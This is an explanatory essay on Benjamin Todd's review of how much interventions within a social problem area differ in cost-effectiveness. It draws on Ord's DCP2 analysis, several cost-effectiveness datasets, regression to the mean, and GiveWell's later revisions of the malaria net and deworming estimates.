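# Benjamin Todd on how much interventions differ in effectiveness

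## The original claim that some interventions do 100 times more good

Benjamin Todd asks how much more good a person can do with the same money or effort by choosing a better way to tackle a social problem. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), he answers that the best ways are about 10 times as effective as the average one, and perhaps as much as 100 times. Todd is president and cofounder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. In 2011 he helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who look for the most effective ways to help others.

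Supporters of effective altruism had for years claimed differences larger than tenfold. They spoke of 50, 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times, often citing a single essay about health in poor countries. Those figures compare different things, so some terms need to be defined first.

An intervention, or solution, is a particular way of tackling a problem, such as handing out malaria nets. Interventions are alternatives within a problem area, or cause, which is a broad issue such as global health or climate change. Cost-effectiveness is the good an intervention does per unit of money or effort. In global health, researchers usually measure this good in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit of ill health. Averting one DALY is roughly the same as giving someone an extra year of healthy life. To calculate the DALYs a condition causes, researchers multiply the years lived with a disability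 by a weight for its severity, then add the years of life lost. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) gives the example of a condition that kills a person five years early and leaves them deaf for their last ten years. With a weight of 33.3 percent for deafness, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs.

In an invented example, ten interventions avert 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 15, 40 and 120 DALYs per $1,000. The median is 5. The two largest values pull the mean up to 20, which is what a donor choosing one at random could expect to avert per $1,000. The best intervention does 120 times as much good as the worst, 24 times as much as the median and 6 times as much as the mean. All three ratios are correct, so a speaker who wants to impress an audience can use the largest.

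If donors funded all ten equally, the top two would do 80 percent of the good. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total, as they do here. Adult height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is six times as tall as the average person. One common heavy-tailed distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

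### Ord's essay on global health

Ord founded Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities. The Center for Global Development, a policy research organisation, published his essay. He considers how to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. That sum pays for one guide dog in the United States, since both the dog and its new owner need training. It could instead pay for operations in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, and cure more than 2,000 people at less than $20 each. If people have equal moral value, Ord reasons, buying the guide dog wastes about 99.95 percent of the good the money could have done.

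He admits that the comparison is unrealistic, because few health budgets let anyone choose between patients in the United States and patients elsewhere. He therefore turns to choices within a single disease in poor countries, HIV/AIDS, using figures from the 2006 second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a large compendium of cost-effectiveness estimates. The least cost-effective option is surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs do 50 times as much good per dollar as the surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child does five times as much as the drugs. Condom distribution does about twice as much good per dollar as preventing transmission from mother to child, and education for high-risk groups such as sex workers does about twice as much as condom distribution. The best of these five programmes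 does 1,400 times as much good per dollar as the worst, though a newcomer might have guessed that all five were about equally worth funding.

The range is even wider across all 108 interventions that Ord took from DCP2, from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money to the most effective intervention would produce about 15,000 times the benefit if the money came from the least effective one, and about 60 times if it came from the median. As in the invented list, the top 20 percent of interventions would produce 80 percent of the benefits if all received equal funding.

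Todd gives the figures as 10,000 and 50, where Ord has 15,000 and 60. Todd's 50 uses the average of the top 2.5 percent of interventions, while Ord used the single best. Ord gives no mean, but Todd later calculated one of 23 DALYs per $1,000. The single best intervention in DCP2 is about 13 times as good as that mean, which is much less striking than 60. Todd also credits Ord with the finding that, if two DCP2 interventions are picked at random, the better one is on average 100 times as cost-effective as the other. Pairs that include a nearly worthless intervention dominate this average, so it doesn't show the typical gain from choosing well. The same calculation on the invented list gives about 15, although the best item there is only 6 times as good as the mean.

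Ord knew that his figures were estimates and that the true differences might be smaller. He points out that if the best intervention were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst. The comparison with the median is less robust. If the figure for the best intervention fell from 300 to 30 and the median stayed at 5, the best would be 6 times as effective as the median instead of 60.

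He also cites the eradication of smallpox, which was more cost-effective than anything in DCP2. It cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 dollars and had saved more than 100 million lives by the time he wrote, or less than $15 per life.

Ord argues that these ratios matter morally, because people who allocate health budgets decide who lives and who dies, and they can easily lose 99 percent of the good they could do if they ignore cost-effectiveness. He says that every plausible ethical theory gives some weight to consequences, and that in these cases helping more people does not require anyone to violate a right or act badly. He accepts that fairness matters too, but doubts that distributing treatment unfairly between city and countryside could be bad enough to cancel 99 percent of a programme's value. Critics can dispute the severity weights used in DALYs. Ord shares some of their worries, but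 replies that reasonable choices might change a DALY figure by a factor of two, while the gaps between interventions are often a hundredfold or more.

Moving money can be nearly as good as raising it. If one programme saves 1,000 lives and another saves 10,000 for the same cost, a funder who switches from the first to the second saves 9,000 more people without raising more money. Ord therefore wants funders to consider every intervention open to them and put most of their money into the very best, which he thinks matters far more than running existing programmes a little more efficiently. This argument does not need a ratio of 15,000, since the programmes in this example differ only by a factor of 10.

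### Reasons to expect large differences

Large differences in one dataset could be a fluke, but Todd has also argued from theory that people should expect them before looking at any numbers. He makes this argument most compactly in 80,000 Hours' *The best solutions are far more effective than others*.

He begins with incentives, which do less to direct money to the best opportunities in charity than in financial markets. An investor who spots a bargain makes money, buys more, and so removes the bargain. Doing good has only weak feedback of this kind. The main rewards are praise and satisfaction, and people can get plenty of both from a programme that achieves little, so money does not reliably flow to whatever works best. In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism and how to argue*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) went through the institutions that might be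 expected to correct this. Markets supply what people will pay for. Governments look after their own citizens and think ahead to the next election. The nonprofit sector could in theory do the rest, but it amounts to a few percent of the economy and has problems of its own.

Todd raised the main problem with this argument in the same conversation. Few interventions are in the heavy tail, so a small number of donors who care about results could fund all of them and leave everyone else with options close to the median. He thought this had happened to some extent with childhood vaccination, where Bill Gates and a group of governments had already funded the easy opportunities.

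His next argument is mathematical. Cost-effectiveness is the good done divided by the cost, and the good done is the product of how many people a programme reaches, how badly off they were and how often the treatment works. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. In an invented example with four such factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 3, the sum has a mean of 8 and a maximum of 12, only one and a half times the mean. The product has a median of 9, a mean of 16 and a maximum of 81, about five times the mean.

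This is a good reason to expect a skewed distribution, but it doesn't determine how wide the distribution is. If each factor varied by only a few percent, the product would be lognormal but hardly spread out. The factors also have to be fairly independent. If programmes that cost ten times as much usually did ten times as much good, dividing by cost would cancel most of the difference. Todd replies that costs and results seem only weakly related in the data he has checked.

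The remaining argument is for people who are unsure how effectiveness is distributed. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to follow a bell curve, where practically nothing does 50 times as much good as the average, or a lognormal distribution, where one intervention in 200 does. (The numbers are again invented.) For that person, the chance that a given intervention is so good is one in 400. That is half the chance under the lognormal distribution but still far more than under the bell curve, so Todd says that people who are torn between the two views should act as if the distribution were heavy-tailed. The strength of this argument depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who gives the lognormal distribution a 2 percent chance ends up at one in 10,000.

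Todd adds by analogy that output among experts in a field is also heavy-tailed, so a similar pattern among ways of doing good would not be very surprising. But a donor can accept all of this and still not know which interventions are outstanding. In the 2020 episode, Todd rested the case for effective altruism on three premises, which were that actions differ greatly in how much good they do, that people can find the best ones with moderate effort, and that common sense does not already favour them. The theoretical arguments mostly support the first premise, and weak feedback lends some support to the third.

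### From 50 times to 1,000 times

Todd says Ord's essay became one of the papers that started the effective altruism movement. He concluded from it that, in choosing a career, one person working on the best interventions in global health could achieve about as much as 50 people working on typical ones.

That line appears in Todd's article on the best solutions, which 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists as first published in September 2021. 80,000 Hours has since edited the page, which now cites the 2023 review, so its present wording is poor evidence of what Todd thought in 2021. According to the current text, the best interventions in an area often achieve over 10 times as much as the average, and sometimes 100 times. It also puts the best DCP2 interventions at 23 times the mean, while the 2023 review puts them at 11 times. The 23 looks like a slip, because the mean itself is 23 DALYs per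 $1,000.

An interview from the same month is a more reliable source. In Clearer Thinking's *How to use your career to have a large impact* (2021), Todd cited a survey in which ordinary people guessed that the best charities were about 50 percent more cost-effective than the average, while global health experts put the difference at around 100 times. He also made his own rough estimate. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, rated malaria nets and deworming at 10 or 20 times the value of giving cash to very poor people, and Todd thought the median charity did somewhat worse than cash, so he put the difference at perhaps 30 to 100 times. He said a person could "maybe" increase their impact a hundredfold within global health alone by choosing carefully. Later in the interview, he said that a hundredfold gain from picking a better solution was often hard to get, and that global health might be an exception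 because it has the data.

Another of Todd's articles from this period, 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, reaches a bigger number by multiplication. A person can look for a more pressing problem, a job that allows a larger contribution to solving it, and work that suits them better. If each search finds an option 10 times as good, the total gain is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 times. Todd does not expect many readers to manage this, because options that are better in every respect are rare and someone who switches to a more pressing problem may end up in work that suits them less. He estimates that people can often find a path with 10 times the impact of their present one, and sometimes over 100 times. The choice of intervention is only one factor in that estimate, included in the size of the contribution a job allows.

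Outside these articles the claim became looser. Some people in the movement cite DCP2 to say that the best charities achieve 10,000 times more than the worst. Others say that the best are 1,000 times better than the average. That is a far stronger claim, and Ord's data cannot support it, because his ratios in the thousands compare the best intervention with the worst. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by the wellbeing they create per dollar, does give a figure of this size. Its best guess is that $1,000 given to the best charities does about as much good as $1 million given to "standard" ones. This figure comes from a global comparison of charities, so it does not measure how much interventions differ within one problem area.

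In *Comparing effective giving to other forms of charitable donations*, Giving What We Can regrets its earlier claim that the best charities are often 100 times better than others, because it may have fed misconceptions. It now prefers to say that many people can easily multiply their own impact by 100. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who works there, made the same distinction on Clearer Thinking, saying he was interested in how much more a given person's money could do than it does now. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, went further and argued that some effective altruists overestimate the differences between charities. He suspected that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in the good an extra donation can be expected to do, and by less than about 5 times within a given field.

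Tomasik's figure for a single field differs greatly from Ord's ratio of 60, which came from one compendium on one subject. Todd recalls that when the essay appeared, people widely assumed the same pattern would hold outside global health, but nobody had checked carefully.

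## What Todd's 2023 review found in the data

To check, Todd collected every dataset he could find that compares the cost-effectiveness of interventions. His colleague Benjamin Hilton did most of the analysis. Five of the sources came from *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, in which Alexander Berger of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked how much better than cash transfers the best interventions could plausibly be. The five were DCP2, the third edition that followed it (DCP3), the World Health Organization's WHO-CHOICE estimates, about 200 British public health measures considered by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and about 370 US social policies assessed by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP).

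Todd added three more datasets. Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock had compared about 20 ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The Education Endowment Foundation keeps a toolkit of teaching methods for British schools. In 2020 Angrist, Evans, Filmer and colleagues compared education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, and Todd used 41 of them. They measured results in learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS), which discount a year at school if pupils learn less than they would in a top-performing system. South Africa's ten years of schooling count as about five, because its test scores are about half of Singapore's.

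For each dataset, Todd divided the average of the top 2.5 percent of interventions by the mean or the median of the whole list.

| Dataset | Unit | Median | Mean | Top 2.5% | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2 | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 5 | 23 | 250 | 50 | 11 |
| DCP3 | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 4 | 17 | 170 | 43 | 10 |
| WHO-CHOICE, average costs | DALYs averted per 1,000 international dollars | 12 | 29 | 310 | 26 | 11 |
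| WHO-CHOICE, incremental costs | DALYs averted per 1,000 international dollars | 7 | 41 | 670 | 96 | 16 |
| NICE | Years of healthy life per £1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 154 | 15 |
| Washington State, harmful programmes excluded | Dollars of benefit per dollar of cost | 5 | 22 | 360 | 72 | 16 |
| Gillingham and Stock | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent avoided per $1,000 | 10 | 23 | 180 | 18 | 8 |
| UK education | Months of schooling per £100 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
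| Low-income education | LAYS per $100 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 219 | 20 |

Some of the ratios 80,000 Hours gives differ from these. Its summary table lists DCP3's values under DCP2's name and gives 7 instead of 11 for the first WHO-CHOICE list. For NICE, it gives 120 times the median, which is probably more accurate than 154, because rounding a median to 0.1 could change the ratio a lot.

Overall, Todd found that the top 2.5 percent of interventions are about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. He says he focused mainly on lists of more than 50 interventions. That would explain why the range leaves out UK education, but the range does include two other short lists, Gillingham and Stock's and the one for low-income education.

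Todd warns that the top 2.5 percent sometimes contains only three or four interventions, and in the short lists it can only be one. A single programme therefore accounts for the 140 in the last row, and for nearly half of all the good in that list. The standard deviation of the logarithms is less sensitive to one extreme value, because it uses every intervention. For the health lists it is between 0.73 and 1.13, so one standard deviation multiplies cost-effectiveness by 5 to 13. For low-income education it is only 0.5, or a factor of about 3, although that list has the largest ratios in the table.

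The share of the good done by the top quarter of each list is a safer guide. If all interventions received equal funding, the top quarter would do 71 to 95 percent of the good in every list except UK education, where it would do 48 percent. This is good evidence that Ord's pattern extends beyond global health, though the exact ratio for any one list is unreliable.

### Narrower fields and harmful programmes

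The Washington State list covers crime, schools, addiction and public health, so its ratio of 16 partly reflects differences between problem areas. Todd was asking about differences within them. In criminal justice alone, the top 2.5 percent do 2.9 times as much good per dollar as the mean (the review prints 3.7). For school programmes the figure is 5.9. Todd expected narrower fields to show less spread, but he adds that a short list may have missed the outliers.

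UK education shows the least spread. Todd suggests that the toolkit covers a smaller variety of interventions, and that most of its figures combine many studies, which makes them less noisy than single estimates. Two smaller collections also show modest differences. Among 19 ways of getting Americans to vote, the best produced 2.7 times as many votes per dollar as the mean. Among personal actions to fight climate change, the best avoided 3.6 times as many emissions as the mean, although those figures ignore how much effort each action takes. Outside health, most single-field lists give ratios to the mean of 2 to 8. The exception is low-income education, whose ratio of 20 depends on one programme.

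About 70 of the Washington State policies, or 19 percent, made people worse off. On average they did $8 of harm per dollar spent, and the worst 2.5 percent of them did $140. The table leaves these policies out. Including them would lower the mean from 22 to about 16, so a policy chosen at random would still do good on average. The best policies would then be roughly 20 times as good as the mean, instead of 16 times.

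Harm was rare in the health data. Berger had discarded negative estimates from the five compilations, and Todd suspects researchers seldom run trials of interventions that look bad from the start. A programme with a positive ratio may still not be worth its cost. In the current school table in WSIPP's *Benefit-Cost Results*, five of 59 programmes have negative benefits, and two more have benefits worth less than a quarter of their cost.

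### AidGrade's bell curve

One large dataset, AidGrade, seemed to contradict all this. It collects the results of trials in international development, and in 2015 Eva Vivalt showed at an effective altruism conference that the effects in its data roughly followed a bell curve. The economist Robin Hanson took this as a sign that the movement was exaggerating, according to *Effectiveness* (2015), a blog post replying to him.

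Vivalt's figures were effect sizes, which measure a change against the normal variation between people. If improved stoves reduce chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations, their effect size is 0.51. Todd replies that donors also need to know the value of the outcome and the cost of the intervention, which effect sizes leave out. An intervention that cures 20 percent of people of the common cold has the same effect size as one that cures 20 percent of people of cancer, and costs can differ between interventions by factors of 10 or 100.

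*Effectiveness* gives further reasons for caution. Some interventions have no natural size, so AidGrade may average a trial that paid families $10 to send a child to school with one that paid $100. Researchers may also avoid studying small effects because detecting them takes large, expensive trials, so the bell curve could partly reflect which trials they chose to run.

Todd found that dividing by cost increased the spread in both DCP2 and the UK education data. WSIPP's school table allows another check because it lists benefits and costs separately, both in dollars. Among the 54 programmes with positive benefits, the largest benefit is 6 times the median, while the highest benefit per dollar is 47 times the median. The programme with the largest benefits, worth $50,997, costs $5,334 and returns about $9.60 per dollar, which is close to the median return. The programme with the highest return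 per dollar costs $12 and has benefits of $5,052, which is below the median benefit.

This supports Todd's point about cost, but it doesn't show that AidGrade's interventions would follow the same pattern. To test that, someone would have to find each intervention's cost per person, convert the outcomes into a common unit such as DALYs, and see how the distribution changed at each step. Todd expects the distribution to become much wider, and most likely lognormal. He would be wrong if the more expensive interventions also had proportionally larger or more valuable effects.

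Effect sizes do not always follow a bell curve. Burton (2012), in *Heavy Tailed Distributions of Effect Sizes in Systematic Reviews of Complex Interventions*, pooled 155 studies of attempts to change how health professionals work and 98 studies of help for people giving up smoking. The effect sizes in both sets had heavy tails, even without accounting for costs.

### Comparing the best with the mean

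Whether the best interventions are 10 or 50 times as good depends mostly on what they are compared with. Todd rejects the worst intervention as a benchmark because many do nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a ratio of any size. The median is a fair benchmark if a donor is known to support something typical. If nothing is known about the donor's choice, Todd treats it as a random pick and uses the mean, since a random pick is sometimes one of the best interventions.

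A donor with a little common sense can narrow the gap further. In the ten-intervention example from the previous section, a donor who can rule out the worse half and then picks at random averts 37.8 DALYs per $1,000 on average, nearly twice the mean of all ten. The best intervention averts only about three times as many.

Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* suggests that most donors probably start closer to the median than to the mean. In the same example, eight of the ten picks do less good than the mean, so most people who chose at random would do less good than the mean. The mean describes what a large group of such donors would achieve on average. Todd's benchmark therefore suits a general claim about how much careful choice is worth, but an individual donor may well have more to gain than it implies.

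His measure also limits how large the ratio can be. If no intervention does harm, the top 2.5 percent can at most do all of the good, which would make their average 40 times the overall mean (1 ÷ 0.025). One critic put this limit at 50, which is correct for the top 2 percent. The measure could not have produced a ratio of 1,000, however good the very best interventions were. The limit would have been 1,000 if he had measured the best one in 1,000 instead.

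The highest ratio in the table is 20, so the limit did not determine the results for the top 2.5 percent. The limit matters to anyone who believes they can find a much rarer intervention. Todd uses similar arithmetic to argue that a donor who can only tell that an intervention is in the top 10 percent can achieve at most about 10 times the mean. He thinks even that would be optimistic in most areas.

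Short lists are also likely to miss the rarest interventions. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law*, tested 93 interventions from DCP3 and found that they fit both a lognormal distribution and a power law, which has a heavier tail. The two differ noticeably only at the far end, where the list has few entries. Under his fitted power law, the share of interventions above a given level of cost-effectiveness falls about thirteenfold each time that level rises tenfold. In a very long list that followed this power law, the top 2.5 percent of interventions would average about 28 times the mean. The figure would be about 16 times for a lognormal distribution with DCP3's spread, and it is 10 times in the actual list.

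Another objection is that a list of studied interventions poorly represents what charities do. Giving What We Can points out that a charity has costs that an estimate for an intervention may leave out. A charity may also have no use for more money, however much good its past spending did. Trials are expensive, so people mostly run them on ideas that already look promising, and the lists contain little lobbying or scientific research. The lists also count every intervention once, whether it receives a thousand dollars or a billion. Todd would like future work to weight interventions by the money spent on them, which could change the results a good deal. If 90 percent of the money in the ten-intervention example went to the worse half, the best intervention would be 21 times as good as the average, instead of 6 times.

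### Education and climate data since the review

Education in poorer countries shows why the weighting matters. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?* (Angrist, Evans and colleagues, 2024) extends the study Todd had used, covering more than 200 evaluations in 52 countries. Governments there spend heavily on textbooks, computers, smaller classes and general teacher training, but the median effect of these on learning is zero when schools get them without other changes. Teaching children according to what they already know, or giving teachers structured lesson plans, can add around three LAYS per $100.

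More than half of the interventions had no statistically significant effect. Angrist and colleagues left these out of their charts of individual programmes, where the best are about ten times as cost-effective as the median. This gap is therefore not directly comparable with the figure of 219 in Todd's data. One of the best programmes, which costs very little, is telling families in Madagascar how much schooling raises earnings. The paper now describes the best programmes as "up to an order of magnitude" more cost-effective than usual practice, whereas a December 2023 draft used the phrase "orders of magnitude".

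For climate policy, the spread depends heavily on how researchers define cost. Hahn, Hendren and colleagues examined 96 policies in *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (2024), which the American Economic Review published in July 2026. They note that Gillingham and Stock's list mixes definitions of cost. For its best entry, a nudge to save energy, the cost is the net resources used, while for home solar panels it is what the government paid. Rebates for efficient appliances cost from −$2 to $474 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, depending on the definition, so some of the spread in Todd's climate data may come from inconsistent accounting.

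Hahn and colleagues instead divided each policy's value to everyone it affects by its net cost to the government. US subsidies for wind power scored 5.87 and those for home solar 3.86, while appliance rebates and payments for scrapping old cars scored close to 1. The range was about sixfold. But this measure pulls many subsidies towards 1, because most of the money goes to people who would have bought the product anyway, and each dollar they receive counts as a dollar of benefit.

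Todd did not have a chance to review the largest source of health data, a registry of more than 10,000 cost-effectiveness analyses. Its size alone would not settle how much interventions differ, because its files do not include the price of drugs and vaccines or how well each intervention worked. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for HIV/AIDS, malaria, syphilis, and tuberculosis in 128 countries* had to take this information from the original articles. Without it, a better intervention would be hard to tell from one studied where prices were lower.

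## How much of the measured difference is real

Todd's datasets describe how well interventions have done, or how well researchers estimate they have done. A donor choosing now needs to know how much they will differ in future, which may be less. Todd illustrates this with a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. The winning ticket turned out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing, but all the tickets were equally valuable before the draw, so nobody could have gained by choosing carefully. Similarly, many programmes may have looked equally promising at the start, and only a handful succeeded.

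Past studies of a programme often help a donor only a little in predicting its next result. The 80,000 Hours review quotes Eva Vivalt, who analysed AidGrade's trials and found that the median prediction from existing studies missed the next result by 99 percent. If earlier studies found that an education programme raised test scores by 0.5 standard deviations, the next result would be as likely to fall below 0 or above 1 as between them. Todd adds that perhaps 20 to 50 percent of studies do not replicate, depending on the field.

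### Regression to the mean

When estimates contain errors, the interventions at the top of a list are there partly because errors raised their estimates. New errors are as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, so the same interventions will usually look less effective when measured again. Researchers Todd spoke to thought the estimates for the better interventions should come down by at least half, and possibly by a factor of ten or more.

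An example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose true cost-effectiveness is lognormally distributed, and each estimate is the true value multiplied by a lognormal error that is as often above 1 as below it. On a logarithmic scale, the squared correlation between estimate and truth is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences. The best guess of an intervention's true distance from the median, on the same scale, is its measured distance multiplied by that share. For an intervention measured at 50 times the median, the best guess is 50 raised to the power of the squared correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 50 to the power 0.81, or about 24 times the median.

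| Correlation between estimate and truth | Best guess (median) ÷ true median | Expected value ÷ true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 50 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.71 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The last column assumes that the measured mean is 4.6 times the measured median, as in DCP2. The ratio to the mean falls more slowly because a few large overestimates also raise the measured mean, so correcting the errors lowers both parts of the ratio.

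Todd cites a similar calculation by the researcher Greg Lewis, in which a correlation of 0.9 roughly halves the cost-effectiveness of the top interventions. Todd repeated it with a correlation of 0.5 and got a 50-fold cut, compared with 19-fold in the illustration. But Lewis's calculation in effect pulls every estimate towards 1 DALY per $100,000, which is 500 times below DCP2's median, and estimates further from that point fall further. Lewis was adjusting an estimate of about 22 DALYs per $1,000 for malaria nets. Pulling that estimate towards DCP2's median instead would cut it only about twofold, even with Todd's lower correlation. Todd offers the 50-fold figure only as proof that the effect can be very large.

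The type of error matters too. Chance variation in a large trial adds or subtracts a modest amount, which would barely affect a list whose best intervention really does 50 times as much good as the median. A mistake about how many people have a disease, however, multiplies the whole estimate and can move an intervention from the middle of a list to the top.

### What happened to DCP2's best interventions

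In 2009 Giving What We Can looked for charities that competently carried out the most cost-effective interventions in DCP2. It then recommended charities that provide malaria nets and deworming, and GiveWell began to recommend the same ones. GiveWell has studied both interventions closely ever since, so its research can be used to test DCP2's original figures.

DCP2 estimated that malaria nets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000, the eighth-best result in the compendium. By 2022 GiveWell's estimate was just under $5,000 per life saved in some countries. Todd counts a life saved as 30 DALYs, which gives about 6 DALYs per $1,000, one-fifteenth of DCP2's figure. He attributes most of the fall to errors in the original estimate and some of it to donors having used up the best opportunities.

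Deworming did even better in DCP2, at $3.41 per DALY for treating worms that spread through soil, second only to hygiene promotion. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how its staff, puzzled by such a low cost, corresponded with six scholars over several months, obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate, and found five errors in it.

Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing a single symptom, cognitive impairment in children with roundworm. The calculation counted every child at risk of the symptom as having it, which overstated the number of cases by a factor of 20. It also applied the figures to the wrong population, which overstated them by another factor of 5. Finally, an official table had swapped the symptom's severity weight with that of a different symptom, so an impairment equivalent to losing 5 to 10 IQ points counted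 as nearly half as bad as death instead of about as bad as anaemia.

Correcting the errors raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, or about 3 DALYs per $1,000. This would move deworming from second place to below DCP2's median. GiveWell thought this cost was too high, partly because DCP2 had left out long-term effects. GiveWell's own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY. For schistosomiasis, another disease caused by worms, DCP2 had printed a cost of $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY when the correct figure was $336 to $692. GiveWell lacked the information to examine DCP2's other estimates as closely, and could not tell how many contained similar mistakes.

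Todd's figures imply that the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming has fallen about 55-fold since DCP2, much more than the factor of about 10 he states. He gives DCP2's estimate as 333 DALYs per $1,000 and says that GiveWell's 2022 model rated deworming about as highly as bednets, which he puts at 6 DALYs per $1,000. The estimated health benefits have fallen even more, because most of the remaining value comes from a small chance that deworming greatly raises people's incomes later in life.

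GiveWell's more recent figures for nets are close to the ones Todd used. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for nets and $3,500 to $4,500 for its other three top programmes. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, all these programmes avert 5 to 9 DALYs per $1,000.

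We can't tell from these falls how far the gap between the best and the average has narrowed because, as Todd notes, nobody has re-estimated DCP2's mean and median in the same way. If the mean were still 23, nets would now be about a quarter as cost-effective as an intervention picked at random. That is hard to believe, so DCP2 probably overestimated many of the other interventions too.

Revising the estimate for the benchmark can change the measured difference as much as revising the estimate for the best intervention. When Todd wrote, GiveWell rated its top charities at around 20 times the value of cash transfers. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reports that GiveWell re-examined the cash programme in 2024 and now thinks the programme does three to four times as much good as previously estimated. A charity that seemed 20 times as good as cash would then be 5 to 7 times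 as good, even if nothing about the charity had changed.

GiveWell has also begun to check its own predictions. It expected a grant for vaccination incentives in Nigeria to avert 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, because the cost per child was half what it had assumed. Its estimate of the deaths averted by a grant for vitamin A supplements fell from 2,200 to 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had thought and more would have received supplements anyway. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* also describes a water programme in which only a third as many people used the chlorine dispensers as estimated, and an earlier grant for nets in the Congo that did about as well as expected.

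The largest of these errors is about fivefold, much smaller than the falls from DCP2's figures. This suggests that careful estimates for a particular place and charity regress less, although four grants are a small sample and the revised figures are themselves estimates. Even a sound trial's results may not hold if conditions change. In trials, vitamin A reduced deaths among young children by 19 percent on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1 to 11 percent in the places it has modelled.

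### Todd's estimate

Todd considers several other corrections. Other funders have already paid for some of the best interventions, and a single measure can leave out important effects. For example, a health programme that spends more on training local staff may avert fewer DALYs per dollar at first but do more good in the long run.

Other corrections would widen the gaps. The datasets usually give one figure for each intervention, but results depend on where it takes place and who carries it out. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and 50 times India's, so a bed net does far more good in Burkina Faso. Todd guesses that plausibly good organisations differ only by about a factor of two in how well they run the same programme. The difference could be greater for complex programmes in which every step has to work. If there are ten such steps, a team with a 95 percent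 chance of success at each one will complete the programme about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a team with an 80 percent chance.

In the data, the top 2.5 percent of measurable interventions in a problem area are 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Todd weighs these considerations by judgement and estimates that the real figure is 3 to 10 times, with the lower end more likely. In the illustration above, correlations between about 0.6 and 0.9 would give nearly the same range.

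He then adds interventions whose effects nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, and guesses that they widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. He bases this guess on his impression of other people's rough estimates, and accepts that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. Multiplying the two ranges gives 6 to 100. He concludes that the best interventions in an area, measurable or not, are about 10 times as effective as the mean, and perhaps as much as 100 times.

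Todd thinks smallpox eradication is compatible with this estimate, despite how cost-effective it was. He uses a cost of $25 per life saved, or around 1,000 DALYs averted per $1,000, which would put it in roughly the top 1 percent of DCP2 interventions. If the true differences are ten times smaller than those in DCP2, it might instead belong in the top 0.1 percent, which he finds reasonable for what was arguably the best buy in global health in the 20th century. Eradication could also have failed, so its expected value beforehand was lower than its measured value.

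### Why Todd prefers a hits-based approach

Todd thinks that in a field with fairly good data, choosing by the data can do 3 to 10 times as much good as picking at random. 80,000 Hours calls this the data-driven approach. People who use it look for measured results, ideally from randomised trials, and support whatever did best. But this excludes anything that can't be tested in advance. A fairly small number of people developed oral rehydration therapy, which now saves around a million lives a year, but no trial could have measured the value of that research before they did it.

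Todd therefore prefers a hits-based approach, looking for interventions that might be among the very best and accepting that most of them will fail. Suppose a tested programme reliably does 5 units of good, and ten untested projects each cost as much as that programme. If nine achieve nothing and the tenth does 100 units, a donor who picks one at random can expect 10 units, twice as much as from the tested programme. Todd thinks people can do better than random by asking how much good a project would do if it succeeded, whether other funders neglect it, and which obstacle is holding the field back. He also sees an opportunity for individuals, because officials who award government grants get blamed for failures and gain little from successes.

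Regression to the mean is a problem for this approach because speculative estimates contain the largest errors. In the earlier illustration, the best guess for a project estimated at 1,000 times the median, with a correlation of 0.5, is less than 6 times the median. The best guess for a well-studied programme measured at only 50 times the median, with a correlation of 0.9, is 24 times. The untested project can still be the better choice if such projects really vary much more than tested ones, but Todd has no data for that part of his estimate.

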